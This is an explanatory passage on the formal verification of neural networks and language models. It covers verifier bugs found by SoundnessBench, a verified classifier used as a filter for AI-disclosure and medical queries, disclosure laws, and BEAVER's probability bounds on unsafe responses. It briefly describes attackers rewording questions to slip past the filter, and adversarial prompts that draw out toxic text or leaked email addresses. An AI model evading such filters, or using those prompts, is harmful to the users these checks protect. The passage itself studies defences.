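The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run the network on the submitted input in a fixed software environment. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct. If they only come within $10^{-4}$ of violating it, the counterexample goes into a separate category. It still earns full points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

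In the example, a tool that submitted the corner $(0.35001, 0.15001)$ would get full points even though the property holds. This scoring is generous, but it does not penalize a tool with a valid proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment makes the results repeatable but does not settle which answer is right in borderline cases, because the environment itself rounds.

### Hidden counterexamples and checkable proofs

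A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer set, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built verification problems with known answers. They chose a point near the edge of each input region and trained the network to misclassify it while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks failed to find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. A verifier that claims to have proved robustness for any of these regions must have a bug.

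Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. The cause was a wrong assumption in a software library that both tools use, and the library's developers have since fixed it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs on other types of network, for reasons that remain unknown. No tool reported a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks, the type used for the text classifiers, but only 31 of the counterexamples were for these networks.

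Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary problems so developers couldn't assume that every property was false. The 2025 competition used a version without them. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that every problem in that version has a counterexample, which makes the test easier to game.

Benchmarks like this can reveal bugs but can't show that a particular proof is right. Proof-producing verifiers, which Isac and colleagues introduced in 2022, write out each proof so that a separate program can check it. For the two-input network, such a proof could be the earlier branch-and-bound argument, which splits on the sign of $q$ and bounds the margin in each half.

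The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the inequalities add up, regardless of how the verifier found the split. It can do this with exact fractions. A small checker is much easier to trust than a large verifier running on a graphics processor. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that the method works only with a specific verifier. The proof also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

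### Sentences outside every verified region

Casadio and colleagues propose using the verified classifier as a filter. If it classifies a message as a question about the chatbot's identity or a request for medical advice, the system gives a safe reply. Otherwise the message goes to the language model. They verify only regions for these critical classes, so the filter can't miss a message that falls within a verified region.

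Most questions will probably fall outside the verified regions. Even after robust training, the regions contained only about a fifth of the reworded robot questions, and those rewordings had helped to define the regions. The classifier still answers questions outside the regions, but the evidence for its reliability there comes from testing. The robustly trained classifier caught 94.66% of the reworded versions of held-out robot questions, compared with 71.86% for the ordinary one. This is good performance, but an attacker can keep trying wordings until one gets through.

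The operator can't treat a message's falling outside every verified region as a warning sign, because harmless messages fall outside too. Proofs for the harmless class would help only if the verified regions covered ordinary conversation, and Casadio and colleagues note that this class has no single meaning to build regions around.

The system can get the same guarantee for messages inside a box more simply, by comparing each message's 30 numbers with the limits of all 3,400 boxes and disclosing whenever the message falls inside one, whatever the classifier's answer. This takes at most 204,000 comparisons, which a computer can do in about a millisecond. It works for every box, including those on which the classifier fails, and needs no verifier, but it adds some false alarms from unrelated sentences in the boxes. A proof remains useful if the classifier has to work alone, but for this filter,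 drawing boxes that contain the questions people will ask matters more than proving a higher percentage of the boxes.

### What disclosure law requires

Casadio and colleagues describe disclosure laws as proposals, and reason that a classifier would in theory have to recognise every question about whether the user is talking to an AI to comply. Several disclosure laws now exist, but their requirements are different. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asks, and a 2025 amendment limits this to clear and unambiguous requests. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that hide what they are in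 order to sell something or influence a vote.

A clear notice at the start of a conversation can do much to meet the European rule without a classifier. Utah's rule is closer to the chatbot example, but "I'm a man, what about you?" may not count as a clear request. The legal case for recognising every possible wording is therefore weaker than Casadio and colleagues suggest. A filter is still worth having, because a chatbot that claims to be human misleads people even if a notice has told them otherwise.

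### The cost of misses and false alarms

A miss could break the law or lead to dangerous medical advice, while a false alarm is usually just an inconvenience. Two standard measures separate these errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

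High recall means few misses, and high precision means that few of the alarms are false. A footnote in the paper by Casadio and colleagues swaps the two definitions, but the main text uses the terms correctly.

Robust training raises recall on robot questions and lowers precision. The effect looks much larger when the questions are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages ask whether the chatbot is a machine. If the error rates on the balanced test set carry over, the Sentence-BERT classifiers would give:

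| Training | Questions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | about 400 |
| Robust | 1 | about 1,700 |

Robust training would catch about seven more questions and cause about 1,300 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than roughly 180 false alarms. That could well be true if a false alarm just adds a line saying that the user is talking to an AI system, but it is less likely if a false alarm makes the chatbot refuse to answer. The tradeoff is much better for medical queries, because the miss rate falls from 7% to 3% while the false alarm rate rises only from about 5% to 7%.

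### Why whole language models need a different kind of proof

If a verifier could handle the language model itself, the operator might not need a filter. Size is only part of the difficulty. Deshmukh and colleagues ran a verifier on a 106-million-parameter network that plans aircraft logistics, and reported proofs for four of ten problems and counterexamples for the other six. A language model is also harder to describe as a single function from inputs to classes, because it produces a probability for every possible next token, samples one, and repeats this with the longer text. The property of interest usually concerns the finished response.

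Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, therefore ask a different question: for one exact prompt, how likely is the model to give an acceptable response? A checking program decides whether each finished response is acceptable. The method keeps a tree of possible responses and repeatedly explores the most probable unfinished one. At any moment, the true probability $P$ of an acceptable response satisfies

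$$\text{mass of accepted responses} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \text{mass of rejected responses}$$

where "mass" means total probability. Suppose the prompt is "Are you a robot?", and a response is acceptable if it doesn't deny being a machine. The model starts with "Yes" 80% of the time, "No" 15% of the time, and something else 5% of the time. After "Yes" it stops 90% of the time, which gives 72% for the complete answer "Yes". After "No" it stops 80% of the time, which gives 12% for the complete answer "No". Three runs of the model are enough to show that $P$ is between 72% and 88%, with the remaining 16% unexplored. If the operator requires at least 90%, the model has already failed.

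Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all far larger than any network in the verification competition. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable response was above 10%. Of 300 prompts meant to draw out toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 as risky and one as safe, and left 18 undecided. A random-sampling method certified only 52 as risky, though it ran the model over three times as often.

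This comparison makes sampling look worse than it is, because the baseline's answers also had to be certain. Twenty random responses of 32 tokens take 640 runs, close to BEAVER's average of 595. If 12 of the 20 responses were toxic, an operator could conclude, with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of error, that the prompt was risky. BEAVER's advantage is that it removes this chance of error and gives the same result every time.

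The method also works best on short responses. The limit was 32 tokens in the tests for toxicity and insecure code, and 16 in the test for leaked email addresses. On the insecure code test, the method could not decide 40% to 54% of the prompts, depending on the model. The number of possible responses grows quickly with length, so a page of medical advice is far too long for it to verify.

BEAVER verifies one prompt at a time rather than a region of inputs. Its result for "Are you a robot?" doesn't carry over to "Are you a robt?", which needs its own run of about two minutes. The proof also assumes that the model samples directly from its own probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over to other sampling settings. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the results to a larger set of prompts by testing a random sample, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. In the email test, they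 found with 95% confidence that each of the five models was risky on at least 42% of the adversarial prompts.

The certificate's meaning also depends on the checking program. The program checks for email addresses by looking for exact matches in a list, which is easy to trust. But it checks for toxicity with another trained classifier, Detoxify, so the certificate is only about responses that Detoxify rates as toxic.
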